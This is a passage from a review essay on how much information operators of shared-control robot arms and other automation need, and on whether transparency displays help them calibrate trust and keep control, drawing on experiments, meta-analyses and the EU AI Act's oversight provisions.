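| 2 | Interactive training | A simulator for practising how to correct a wrong guess |
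| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done | An answer to "Why did you move right?" |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | An answer to "What will you do if I let go?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | A commentary that becomes shorter as the user gains experience |

Hayes and Shah's method answers the kinds of questions found at levels 3 and 4. The standard gives designers and buyers a common scale, but it doesn't require manufacturers to reach any particular level. A higher level isn't necessarily better for someone who is steering, because a continuous explanation takes attention. The levels describe the kind of explanation a user receives, not its accuracy, so a system could give a level 3 answer that is fluent but wrong.

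The relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for deployers, the people or organisations that use it professionally, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output, but this is not a general requirement to explain every action.

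Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. The Act also expects them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must be able to disregard or override the output and bring the system to a safe stop. Providing a safe stop for a shared-control arm would need some thought, because in a system like that of Liu and colleagues, releasing the joystick, the most natural way to stop, gives the robot full control.

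These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The Act may still do little for the person in the wheelchair. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the device, and simpler devices don't need that assessment. The definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A hospital that lends out a robot arm would be entitled to the information in Article 13, but someone who buys the same arm to help them eat at home is not a deployer.

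## How much information operators need

If a designer adopted every proposal so far, the user of a wheelchair-mounted arm would get a frame around the inferred goal, a confidence score for every object, a predicted path, the reasons for the guess and a voice reading it all aloud. Some researchers think operators understand the machine better when they have more of this information. Others think operators can use only one or two facts while steering because their hands and eyes are busy.

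The example of the cup and the bottle supports both sides. A frame around the bottle looks the same whether the robot gives the bottle a probability of 0.55, 0.82 or 0.99. But if each push to the left doubles the odds of the cup, the operator needs one push to correct the robot at 0.55, three at 0.82 and seven at 0.99. At 0.99 it might be quicker to stop and start again, but the operator couldn't tell that from the frame alone.

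An operator who spends two seconds reading a score on a tablet lets the arm drift another 1.6 centimetres the wrong way. If they push while they read, that push lowers the score from 82 to 69 per cent, so the figure they are reading is out of date.

Few people argue for telling operators nothing, at least when a machine can fail dangerously. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The developers of MCAS meant it to work unnoticed. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two of the aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The disagreement is about how much more information to give operators once they can tell what the machine is doing.

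### Four kinds of feedback on one robot

The most direct test of how much information operators need in shared autonomy is an experiment by Belsare and colleagues. It compared sparse feedback, which gave only the inferred goal, with rich feedback, which added confidence scores. Each type had a visual and a spoken version, and the other two conditions were joystick control and shared control without feedback. The 25 participants practised with all six conditions before using them in both tasks.

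In the shelving task, participants put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the recycling task, six objects were cluttered together, and participants had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can into the right bins, in that order.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of time the robot's inferred goal matched the task's goal, and corrections as how often the inferred goal switched during a trial. Feedback improved both measures in both tasks. The visual displays reduced switches the most, but the four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on either measure.

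Belsare and colleagues treat each switch as a sign that the operator was correcting the robot. This is reasonable because the software stayed the same throughout and its guess depended on the joystick, so fewer switches probably mean steadier steering. The count alone would be a poor measure, since a robot that picked the wrong object and stuck to it would never switch, but agreement also improved in this study.

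The inferred goal alone seems to have been enough for steering. The comparison is slightly less decisive, though, because the rich visual display also marked the most likely object, and people could ignore everything else on it. One participant, who said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers," was in effect using the sparse display both times.

What people liked depended much more on the task. After each one, participants chose their favourite condition:

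| Condition | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Shared control without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Spoken, inferred goal only | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken, with confidence scores | 0% | 8% |
| Visual, inferred goal only | 24% | 48% |
| Visual, with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |

After the shelving task, 13 of the 25 participants preferred the visual display with scores, but only four did after the recycling task. Belsare and colleagues think the scores helped people follow the robot's reasoning in a simple scene but overwhelmed them in a crowded one. A frame, a label and a number for each of six objects take up much of a tablet screen.

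Practice could also explain the change. The paper reports shuffling the order of conditions within each task but doesn't mention shuffling the order of the tasks. If everyone did the shelving first, some people may have enjoyed the scores while the robot was new and lost interest once they knew how it behaved.

Spoken scores were unpopular in both tasks. The same amount of information can be harmless on a screen but too much when spoken, because a listener can't skip a sentence the way a viewer can skip a number. The sentences also came most often when the robot kept changing its guess, which is when the operator was busiest. One participant was too distracted by them to concentrate. A few people liked the brief spoken version best because a single word let them keep their eyes on the arm.

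Participants also rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale. The only significant rise was for the sparse visual display in the recycling task, where trust averaged 5.52, compared with 4.56 without feedback. In the shelving task, trust with the same display averaged 5.28, compared with 4.40, but this difference missed significance after a correction for testing several displays at once. The gains of 0.96 and 0.88 points are too similar to suggest that the display builds trust only in cluttered scenes.

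The participants knew which condition they were in, so some of their ratings may reflect what they expected of it. The robot sometimes guessed wrong, but the paper doesn't mention any planned failures, such as removing an object from the robot's list of goals or giving it a faulty joystick axis. Richer information might be most useful during such failures. For example, a user who wanted a spoon could not learn from a single frame around the cup that the spoon was missing from the robot's list.

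### Judging, supervising and watching

Most of the older evidence comes from people who were not steering. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the 17 experiments in their review by screening 1,575 papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021. The reviewers could not pool the results because the experimenters reported their statistics too differently, so they grouped the results by the participants' task.

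When participants judged a machine's proposals, such as a plan for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, more information generally helped them tell good proposals from bad ones and did not change their workload. With more information, they decided faster in two experiments, more slowly in one and at the same speed in another.

In experiments where participants supervised a machine, more information was mostly associated with better situation awareness, lower workload and better performance. In two of these experiments, situation awareness improved and workload fell when unmanned aircraft sent messages about what they could still do themselves, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." Operators can learn exactly which part of the job is theirs from this short message, but not from a gauge showing the robot's share at 60 per cent.

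Experiments in which participants only watched show no clear pattern. Only one of these experiments measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them.

Steering a shared-control arm is most similar to supervising, which is encouraging for transparency, but a supervisor doesn't have to steer continuously. Only one of the 17 studies came from robotics.

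Giving operators more information does not always help. In one experiment, a robot reported what it saw and how it was responding, for instance that it was turning because there was an obstacle. Adding that it turned "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve situation awareness, presumably because people had already worked that out. In another experiment, a robotic squad member's display also showed the factors underlying the information already on it, and there was again no gain. Designers deciding whether to show a fact could first ask whether operators would guess it anyway.

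The review offers little evidence that more information overloads people. Only two of the 17 studies found a rise in workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, as one would expect if it showed more. In the other, the increase was mainly in a questionnaire item on physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Both effects matter for someone who is steering, but they fall well short of overload.

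More information did not always help, however. Bhaskara reviewed five experiments from 2015 and 2016 and found that showing a machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two experiments by Wright and colleagues, adding more information beyond that made performance worse. Skraaning and colleagues later concluded that performance in experiments based on the SAT model did not reliably improve from one level to the next.

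### Two kinds of automation in a nuclear control room

Most experiments in the review used students or members of the public. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

In two of Jamieson and Skraaning's three experiments, the automation consisted of many small devices spread through the plant. They describe such devices in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure and power. Interlocks block actions when they would be unsafe. Limitations and protections keep values within preset operating and safety limits, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

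Automatic devices can hide a fault from the crew, much as the autopilots in Norman's examples did. If a pipe leaks slowly, a controller may open a valve further to hold the pressure, so the pressure gauge still looks normal. The transparent design therefore showed automatic activity next to the component concerned and announced it aloud. Extra displays let crews follow controllers and programs in detail.

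According to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews given more to look at and listen to responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals. They also found their tasks less complex, despite the extra information. A display that shows that a valve has opened saves operators the effort of inferring it from several gauges.

One of these experiments also varied how much the spoken feedback told operators. The operators, who were professionals, reported better situation awareness when the feedback gave both the failure and its cause than when it gave only the failure or when there was no spoken feedback. This result favours fuller disclosure, but the experiment measured awareness with a questionnaire, and van de Merwe and colleagues caution that this questionnaire may measure how confident people are in their awareness instead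 of how aware they are.

In the last experiment, a single automatic system did the crew's work, carrying out procedures and taking the plant through a cold start-up. Two extra displays showed which step the system had reached, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. The displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or the crews' success in reaching their goals. Crews with the displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

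van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This would be a warning to anyone who plans to mount a tablet on a wheelchair. But the kind of automation had changed as well as the position of the information, and the component experiments had also used some dedicated displays. The results can't show how much of the difference was due to the separate screens. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent, without ruling it out.

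The crews may also have needed the displays less than the designers expected. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 simulator experiment that appears to be the same one, since automation took the plant from cold start-up to 50 per cent power and transparency was one of the variables. The operators were not used to automation that ran the whole plant, so the researchers looked for moments when the operators had lost track of it. They identified 17 probable episodes but did not find the decline in performance they had anticipated.

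The tablet in the experiment by Belsare and colleagues was also a separate screen, but it still helped, probably in part because it showed the frame on a camera image of the objects, so people could see the task and the robot's prediction together. A tablet that listed probabilities and planned movements would have been more like the displays that failed in the control room.

### What happens when the results are pooled

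Two attempts to combine the experiments statistically reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, covered both normal operation and automation failures. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises their findings: transparency had a large effect on people's accuracy when working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend on the automation more.

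A large effect conventionally means a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a medium one about 0.5. If Sargent and colleagues used that convention, the average person using the more transparent system was more accurate than about 79 per cent of people using the less transparent one, and faster than about 69 per cent. These would be impressive gains for a change to a display.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have had an effect, because if some designs help a great deal and others do harm, as in the nuclear experiments, ten studies can easily leave the average too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The more favourable analysis also separated accuracy from speed, and a general measure of performance may hide differences between the two.

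Designers can't tell from either average how much to show. In some of the experiments that Sargent and colleagues pooled, people saw the raw data behind a machine's advice. In others, they saw the machine's confidence or were taught how its algorithms worked. A strong effect of one kind of help could hide a weak effect of another in the average.

Confidence scores may help operators less than other information about the system. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports an experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles with automated advice. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which showing a machine's reasoning and predictions improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. In an experiment by Belsare and colleagues, adding confidence scores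 made no significant difference to steering. However, Mercado and colleagues found that people trusted a planner more only when it showed its uncertainty.

A probability may be unhelpful because it leaves the operator to work out what to do. The operator at the start of this section would benefit from knowing whether the robot needed one more push or seven, but few people can work out seven pushes from 99 per cent while steering. A display that showed "keep pushing" or "stop and restart" would give them the part they can use. The experiments described here did not test such a display.

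Transparency seems to add little time when people are judging advice. Most studies find that it speeds up decisions or leaves their speed unchanged, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with unmanned vehicles, higher transparency also shortened decision time and reduced perceived workload. However, displays in this research have usually combined extra information with a recommendation, and people may decide quickly by agreeing with the recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency* criticises earlier work for combining the two and tries to separate them.

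Researchers have begun to study professionals who work under time pressure. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists nautical navigation among the areas where studies of experts have generally supported transparency, but advises care there because decisions can be urgent. Even so, a ship's navigator often has minutes to decide, while the user of a robotic arm that is drifting towards the wrong object has a few seconds.

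### A machine that needs less explaining

Operators need fewer explanations from a machine that processes information the way they do. Researchers call this match strategic conformance. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that it seems to make people accept a system's proposals more often and respond to them sooner, and they suggest that systems that make sense to people take less work to supervise.

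The cup and bottle example shows how this could work in shared control. The robot inferred that the operator wanted the bottle because its model treated the swing to the right as nine times as likely from someone who wanted the bottle as from someone who wanted the cup. A person watching would have seen that the operator was avoiding the tray. Suppose the model had taken the tray into account and treated the swing as only 1.2 times as likely from someone who wanted the bottle. The later push to the left would then have halved the odds of bottle to cup from 1.2:1 to 0.6:1. The bottle's probability would be about 0.38 instead of 0.82, and the robot would already be helping the operator towards the cup.

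If a better model of the person prevented the mistake, the operator would have much less use for scores or reasons, because there would be no mistake to explain. A frame around the cup would still help by showing them that they could let go of the controls. A better model is therefore an attractive alternative to a fuller display.

Making a machine reason like its operator has limits. The machine is likely to make the same mistakes as the operator, and its bad proposals will seem sensible to them. Sometimes a machine is useful because it reasons differently, like the table-clearing robot that guides its user to the better of two bottles. People also differ from one another, as Dragan and Srinivasa found when they asked what people expected of their robot, so it isn't obvious whose reasoning a robot should copy.

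A less ambitious approach keeps the machine's reasoning as it is but presents it in the order in which people think. Van de Merwe and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance system on an autonomous ship. Its display could box and label the objects it has detected, mark the ones that pose a risk, and then show the possible routes with the best one highlighted. An operator could see which stage had gone wrong. On a wheelchair-mounted arm, a spoon without a box around it would show that the camera had missed it. The reviewers say this approach still needs testing. It also brings back a fairly full display, so it would suit an operator who has stopped to find a fault better than one who is still steering.

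### Ten people per experiment

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to shared autonomy, partly because experiments in the field are so small. The survey by Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 participants, and that excludes the 41 papers with fewer than two, which usually had no user study or only a demonstration by the researchers themselves.

If ten people each try two displays and researchers use the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the difference between the displays has to be about one standard deviation for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is more than what is conventionally called a "large" difference. They would detect a medium difference, half a standard deviation, only about three times in ten.

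When such a small study finds a significant difference, it tends to overestimate its size. With ten people, the observed difference has to exceed about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every study of this size that detects it will report a larger one. Journals and conferences tend to favour significant results, so a designer who read only those results would expect too much from a new display.

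Belsare and colleagues had 25 participants, more than most studies, but a study of that size would still miss a medium-sized difference between two displays about a third of the time, and more often once it corrects for comparing five conditions, as theirs did. Their finding that feedback is better than no feedback is fairly secure, because it held for all four kinds of feedback in both tasks. Their failure to find a difference between sparse and rich feedback is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

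Small samples are easier to justify when the participants are the people who will use the system. Hagenow and colleagues note that the smaller studies often recruited experts such as surgeons. Ten surgeons may well tell a designer more about a surgical robot than a hundred students would. The surveyed papers also used many different measures, often invented for a single task, so the results of small studies are hard to pool.

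Transparency studies have somewhat larger samples. The 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 176 participants each. But 12 of them used people without expertise in the task, and most participants were evaluating or watching a machine. Designers of shared-control arms therefore have to choose between larger experiments on other activities and smaller ones on shared control.

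To detect a benefit as small as 0.2 standard deviations from adding confidence scores to a simple frame, researchers would need about 200 people to try the frame with and without them. At 75 minutes each, that is 250 hours in the laboratory. It may be more practical to lend robotic arms to a few people who need them and alternate the displays from week to week. This would test far fewer people but show which information they still look at after a hundred meals.

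## Whether transparency leads operators to trust the system when they should

A display can make an operator trust a robot arm more without helping them tell when its guesses are wrong. If the arm is usually right, the operator may still do better because they interfere less. But they will be slower to stop the arm when it reaches for the wrong object.

Reported trust, reliance and correct reliance are different. Reported trust is how much operators say they trust the system on a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they go along with it. Correct reliance is going along with the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

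Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that depends on trust and other factors. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in themselves. In one experiment Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

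Reported trust is hard to measure, since scores on two of the questionnaires researchers use are only weakly related. It can also be a poor predictor of how closely someone watches a machine. Lee and See describe a study in which, when a machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53 per cent of its failures and low scorers detected 19 per cent.

Suppose a program proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are correct, and three operators decide which to accept. (The numbers are invented.)

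| Operator | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every plan | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 plans at random | 64 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Checks each plan | 76 | 5 | 15 | 91 |

The operator who accepts every plan is right 80 times and catches no errors. The one who checks accepts 81 plans, catches 15 of the 20 errors and is right 91 times. The operator who chooses at random accepts almost as many plans as the one who checks but makes 23 fewer right decisions, so counting acceptances would hardly distinguish the two.

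The random operator's acceptance rate also matches the program's reliability exactly, so calibrated trust has to mean more than accepting the right share of advice. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) sets a stricter test, requiring no misuse (accepting wrong advice) and no disuse (rejecting correct advice). Even the careful operator fails this test, with five cases of misuse and four of disuse.

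A more practical goal is for trust to change with the circumstances, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. When a wheelchair-mounted arm predicts whether its user wants the cup or the bottle, the user should trust the prediction more if the two objects are far apart than if they are side by side.

### Letting trust follow ability

Lee and See argue that people rely on trust when a machine is too complicated to understand completely. An interface that shows the machine's performance, process and purpose should then let operators match their trust to what the machine can do.

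Each kind of information covers a gap left by the others. A record of performance might show that the arm picks the right object nine times in ten, but not which reaches will fail. An operator who understands the process by which the arm infers the goal from the joystick's direction can expect trouble after steering around a tray. An operator who knows that the arm was designed to fetch objects has a reason to be careful about using it to pour hot tea, even if it has never spilled anything.

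In "Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance", Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice if people can tell when to rely on it.

Researchers who built interfaces on the SAT model, which has levels for state, reasoning and projections, reported early success. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that in tests of two military interfaces, participants calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased.

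Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the idea on people directing unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a program recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Each participant worked with three versions of the display. Bhaskara gives the results, from which the figures for the basic version follow by subtraction:

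| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Response times and workload did not differ between the versions. If these rates applied to the 100 plans in the first table, people with the basic display would make about 72 right decisions, fewer than if they had accepted every plan. Adding the reasoning to the display would raise the total to 83, and adding the uncertainty would raise it to 87.

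This evidence supports the optimists because people became better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. The trust questionnaire alone would not have shown all of this improvement, since showing the reasoning improved decisions without significantly raising trust.

Later experiments of the same type gave less consistent results. Stowers and colleagues found that people correctly accepted advice most often with the fullest display, but Bhaskara notes that they did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. In two more recent experiments summarised in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with fuller displays were better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the program, so most of the gain came from accepting good advice. However, in an experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues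 published in 2021, people given more transparency rejected less of the incorrect advice and became worse at distinguishing it from correct advice.

The typical benefit is probably modest. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) chose their sample size by assuming an accuracy improvement of 0.43 standard deviations, which they based on their earlier studies and described as a small to medium effect.

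### Good reasons for a bad plan

Sceptics point out that showing a reason beside a recommendation makes the recommendation more convincing, whether or not it is correct. If a planner fails to account for a storm, its display may still show clear, well-organised reasons for flying into it. The operator can find the mistake only by comparing the display with another source, such as the weather map. An operator who reads the reasons and skips this comparison may be worse off than one who saw no reasons and felt obliged to check the map.

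Presentation alone can increase operators' trust in a system. In older studies that Lee and See review, more realistic images made people trust and use a target-detection aid more, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, even though neither realism nor detail improved the advice.

Wright and colleagues studied complacency in people guiding a convoy through a simulated town. A program sometimes recommended changing the route. Participants also had to answer messages and look out for threats, which gave them reason to accept the recommendation and move on. The basic display showed only the recommendation. A second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also showed how long ago the report had come in.

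Bhaskara reports that people accepted the fewest wrong recommendations when they saw the reason. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument. But when the display also gave the age of the report, wrong acceptances rose again, to a level not significantly different from that with no reason. Wrongful rejections were the same throughout.

Trust ratings were lowest for the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances and highest for the fullest display. The differences were slight, but a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the fullest display, even though people caught fewer of the program's mistakes with it.

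Bhaskara suggests that too much information may have left people out of touch with the task and more complacent. But one short line is not much information, and Wright and colleagues thought the line might have created ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report of fog is an hour old still doesn't know whether the fog has lifted. Mercado and colleagues added specific uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. These gave people something to check, which may be why the added information helped.

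Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how serious a mistake would be. On high-risk missions, people checked the program's advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. With more transparency, people checked the advice less, but their decisions were no more accurate. More transparency also removed the extra time that high-risk missions had taken.

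Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people reached equally good decisions with less effort. That is fair as long as the display is accurate, but people who have stopped checking will miss any mistakes it contains.

### A program that is right nine times in ten

Operators should be most complacent with a machine that rarely fails. To test this, Gegoff and colleagues varied both reliability and transparency in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). They gave each of 193 participants 120 missions and a program that recommended one of two vehicles. The program was reliable 65 per cent of the time for half of the participants and 90 per cent of the time for the rest.

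The simpler display compared the vehicles' scores for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. The fuller display also showed how the program had calculated each score. If the map showed that a hazard would add 14 minutes to a journey but the program had added only 10, the fuller display included the 10-minute figure, so people who compared the two numbers could catch the error.

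Overall, the fuller display made decisions faster and more accurate. With the simpler display, people rejected correct advice more often when it came from the less reliable program. The fuller display eliminated this difference, but it did not change people's tendency to accept wrong advice more often when it came from the more reliable program.

This is probably because people who expect good advice don't compare the numbers. The researchers point out that checking less can be a sensible response to a good record. Lee and See mention the similar idea that an operator may be weighing the effort of constant monitoring against the chance of a failure.

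The sensible response can even produce fewer mistakes in total. If an operator catches 80 per cent of the errors of a program that is wrong 35 times in 100, seven errors get through. If the same operator catches only half the errors of a program that is wrong 10 times in 100, five get through. The operator's rate of misuse is higher with the more reliable program, but they are still better off with it unless its rare errors do more damage, as with a robot arm that seldom spills anything but occasionally spills boiling water.

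People also monitor a system less well when they have other tasks. According to Lee and See, operators detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed more when they had several. The pattern held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults. Someone eating with a robot arm while talking to a friend is more like an operator with several tasks.

Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested whether time pressure would weaken the effect of transparency, and this gap remains. The 2023 experiment gave everyone up to 60 seconds per decision, long enough for an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second to cover six metres, and did not vary the limit.

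The driver of a partly automated car may have only a second or two to react. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, surveyed 206 people with driving licences about two imagined journeys. In one, another car cuts in on a motorway. In the other, the automated car slows to 20 km/h on an empty street before a school comes into view. Participants saw pictures of a dashboard showing either little or a lot of information and chose what they would do, from letting the car drive to taking over.

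The paper concludes that the amount of information influenced trust, but it reports only preliminary correlations and doesn't compare the two displays, so the evidence for this is still weak. The correlations are more useful for distinguishing trust from reliance. People who trusted the car on the motorway also tended to trust it near the school (a correlation of 0.58), but the amount of automation they accepted on one journey was unrelated to the amount they accepted on the other. Trust seems to have been a fairly stable attitude, while the decision to let the car drive depended on the road.

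One participant said something similar: "I am willing to trust the car, but will remain cautious". A survey with pictures can't show whether that person would brake in time.

### Showing doubt

If operators over-trust a system because its output usually looks certain, an obvious remedy is to show them when the output is uncertain, so they can save their checking for those cases.

Suppose the earlier program, which gets 80 of 100 plans right, marks 30 plans as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. An operator who checks those 30 perfectly and accepts the rest makes 95 right decisions. An operator who rejects all 30 throws out 15 correct plans and makes 80 right decisions, the same number as someone who accepts every plan.

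McGuirl and Sarter ran an experiment with pilots who used a system that advised them on handling ice forming in flight. Some pilots saw the system's current confidence in its advice, while others saw only its overall reliability. Those who saw the current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that many of them reported always disagreeing when confidence was low, which was a mistake whenever the advice was correct.

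The same paper, from 2024, describes a larger test with 131 students. The program they used was right 75 per cent of the time, and for about half the students, it labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, workload or trust. But when the label was "somewhat" confident, students took longer and rejected more advice, both wrong and correct, so they were less willing to agree with the program but no better at judging when they should.

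The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would lead people to check the program's reasoning at the right moments, but they found no such interaction between the label and the fuller display. Bartlett and McCarley had similar results with a simpler task, in which people decided whether a picture contained more orange or more blue dots. Seeing the aid's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage did not help people use the aid better.

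These results seem to conflict with those of Mercado and colleagues, where showing uncertainty raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points. The 2024 paper's distinction between doubt about the surroundings and confidence in the advice as a whole may explain the difference. An operator who reads that fog may slow a vehicle can look at the fog and judge for themselves, while "somewhat confident" tells them only that something may be wrong, not what to check.

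For a robot arm, the message "the cup and the bottle are too close to tell apart" would therefore probably be more useful than "58 per cent", because the user could then steer away from the bottle.

Uncertainty displays should not have to raise trust ratings to be considered successful. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that operators' trust did not increase further when the interface added uncertainty. If the display reveals a weakness in the machine's plan, an unchanged rating may be appropriate.

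### Practising on failures

A designer can also deal with over-trust before the operator starts work. Alonso and de la Puente list both training and interface design as ways to calibrate trust. A therapist could set a robot arm to choose the wrong object in a few practice reaches with plastic cups, so the user learns what a mistake looks like while nothing can break.

The evidence that transparency helps operators trust a system when they should is encouraging but indirect. Lee and See describe work in which training helped air traffic controllers adjust their trust to how reliable a decision aid was in different situations. In another study, pilots divided their attention better between a system's predictions of other aircraft's paths and the raw data when they knew the system was imperfect. In a flight simulation, participants became substantially better at detecting later failures after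 ten minutes of manually controlling a task that had been automatic. None of these studies quite tests deliberate failures, but they suggest that both knowledge and practice can help.

People who first use a machine when it is performing at its worst continue to trust and use it less after it improves, according to Lee and See. Small unpredictable faults also damage trust more than large constant ones. A training session that opened with random mistakes could therefore lead a user to give up on a good arm. It would make more sense to start with easy reaches, then show failures in a situation the user can recognise, such as two objects side by side.

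Seeing a program fail is not enough on its own to prevent misuse. In the 2023 experiment with 120 missions, Gegoff and colleagues told participants after every mission whether the advice had been correct and whether the information behind it was accurate. People with the 90 per cent reliable program would have seen about a dozen failures, but the extra misuse remained.

Reminders did not work either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system reminded some participants, whenever their trust was inappropriate, to take their time and check the display carefully. Their decisions were no more accurate than those of participants who got no reminder. People can know that a program makes mistakes without knowing where to look for the next one, so training may need to include practice at finding errors as well as proof that they occur.

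### Steering without proposals

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks in which people accept or reject a proposal. Continuous shared steering is not that type of task, or either of the other types in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. A person who shares control of a robot arm never gets a plan to approve. The arm is already moving and keeps moving if they do nothing, so inattention has the same effect as acceptance. In some systems, letting go of the joystick even hands over full control.

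Reliance is also harder to define in shared autonomy. For simplicity, Lee and See treat it as switching a machine on or off, but they acknowledge that it is often a matter of degree. An operator who pushes against a robot arm may be rejecting its goal or just adjusting its path, and a relaxed grip may reflect trust or fatigue. The trust ratings that Belsare and colleagues collected from people steering an arm can't distinguish these cases.

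The results may not carry over for another reason. *Deciphering automation transparency* tested extra information with and without the recommendation that usually comes with it. The extra information improved people's decisions only when they also got a recommendation, even though they seemed to examine it more closely without one. It isn't clear which condition is closer to shared steering, because a frame around the bottle looks a little like a recommendation but shows what the arm is already doing.

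Shared steering has an advantage over advice because users are the authority on their own goals. Even a fluent explanation won't convince someone who wants the cup that they want the bottle. But they may not notice the frame, or may notice it too late. They are also easier to mislead about things they can't judge for themselves, such as whether the gripper has a firm hold on the cup.

An experiment on whether operators rely on the arm correctly while steering would need to deliberately make the arm infer the wrong goal in some reaches. Researchers could then measure two things that a good display should reduce: how far the arm travels toward the wrong goal before the operator steers against it, and how often the operator resists a correct guess.

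Complacency is hard to study because it takes time to develop, so the system's wrong guesses have to be rare. If the system guessed wrong on one in fifty reaches and each reach took ten seconds, a participant would spend more than eight minutes reaching to produce one failure. The participant would then be on guard, and the researchers would need someone new.

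## Whether understanding the system gives operators control of it

An operator can know exactly what a machine is about to do and still be unable to stop it. Suppose an operator who wants the cup sees the frame around the bottle and understands why it is there. The gripper is 2 centimetres from the bottle and moving towards it at 0.8 centimetres per second, so the operator has 2.5 seconds. Correcting the robot's guess takes three more pushes, and if each takes a second, the gripper will hit the bottle before the operator finishes.

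A better display wouldn't help at this point. The operator needs more authority, such as more control over the arm's motion or a button to reject the bottle as the target. Without it, they need more time, or enough skill to switch off the assistance and steer the seven-jointed arm alone.

### Levels of autonomy

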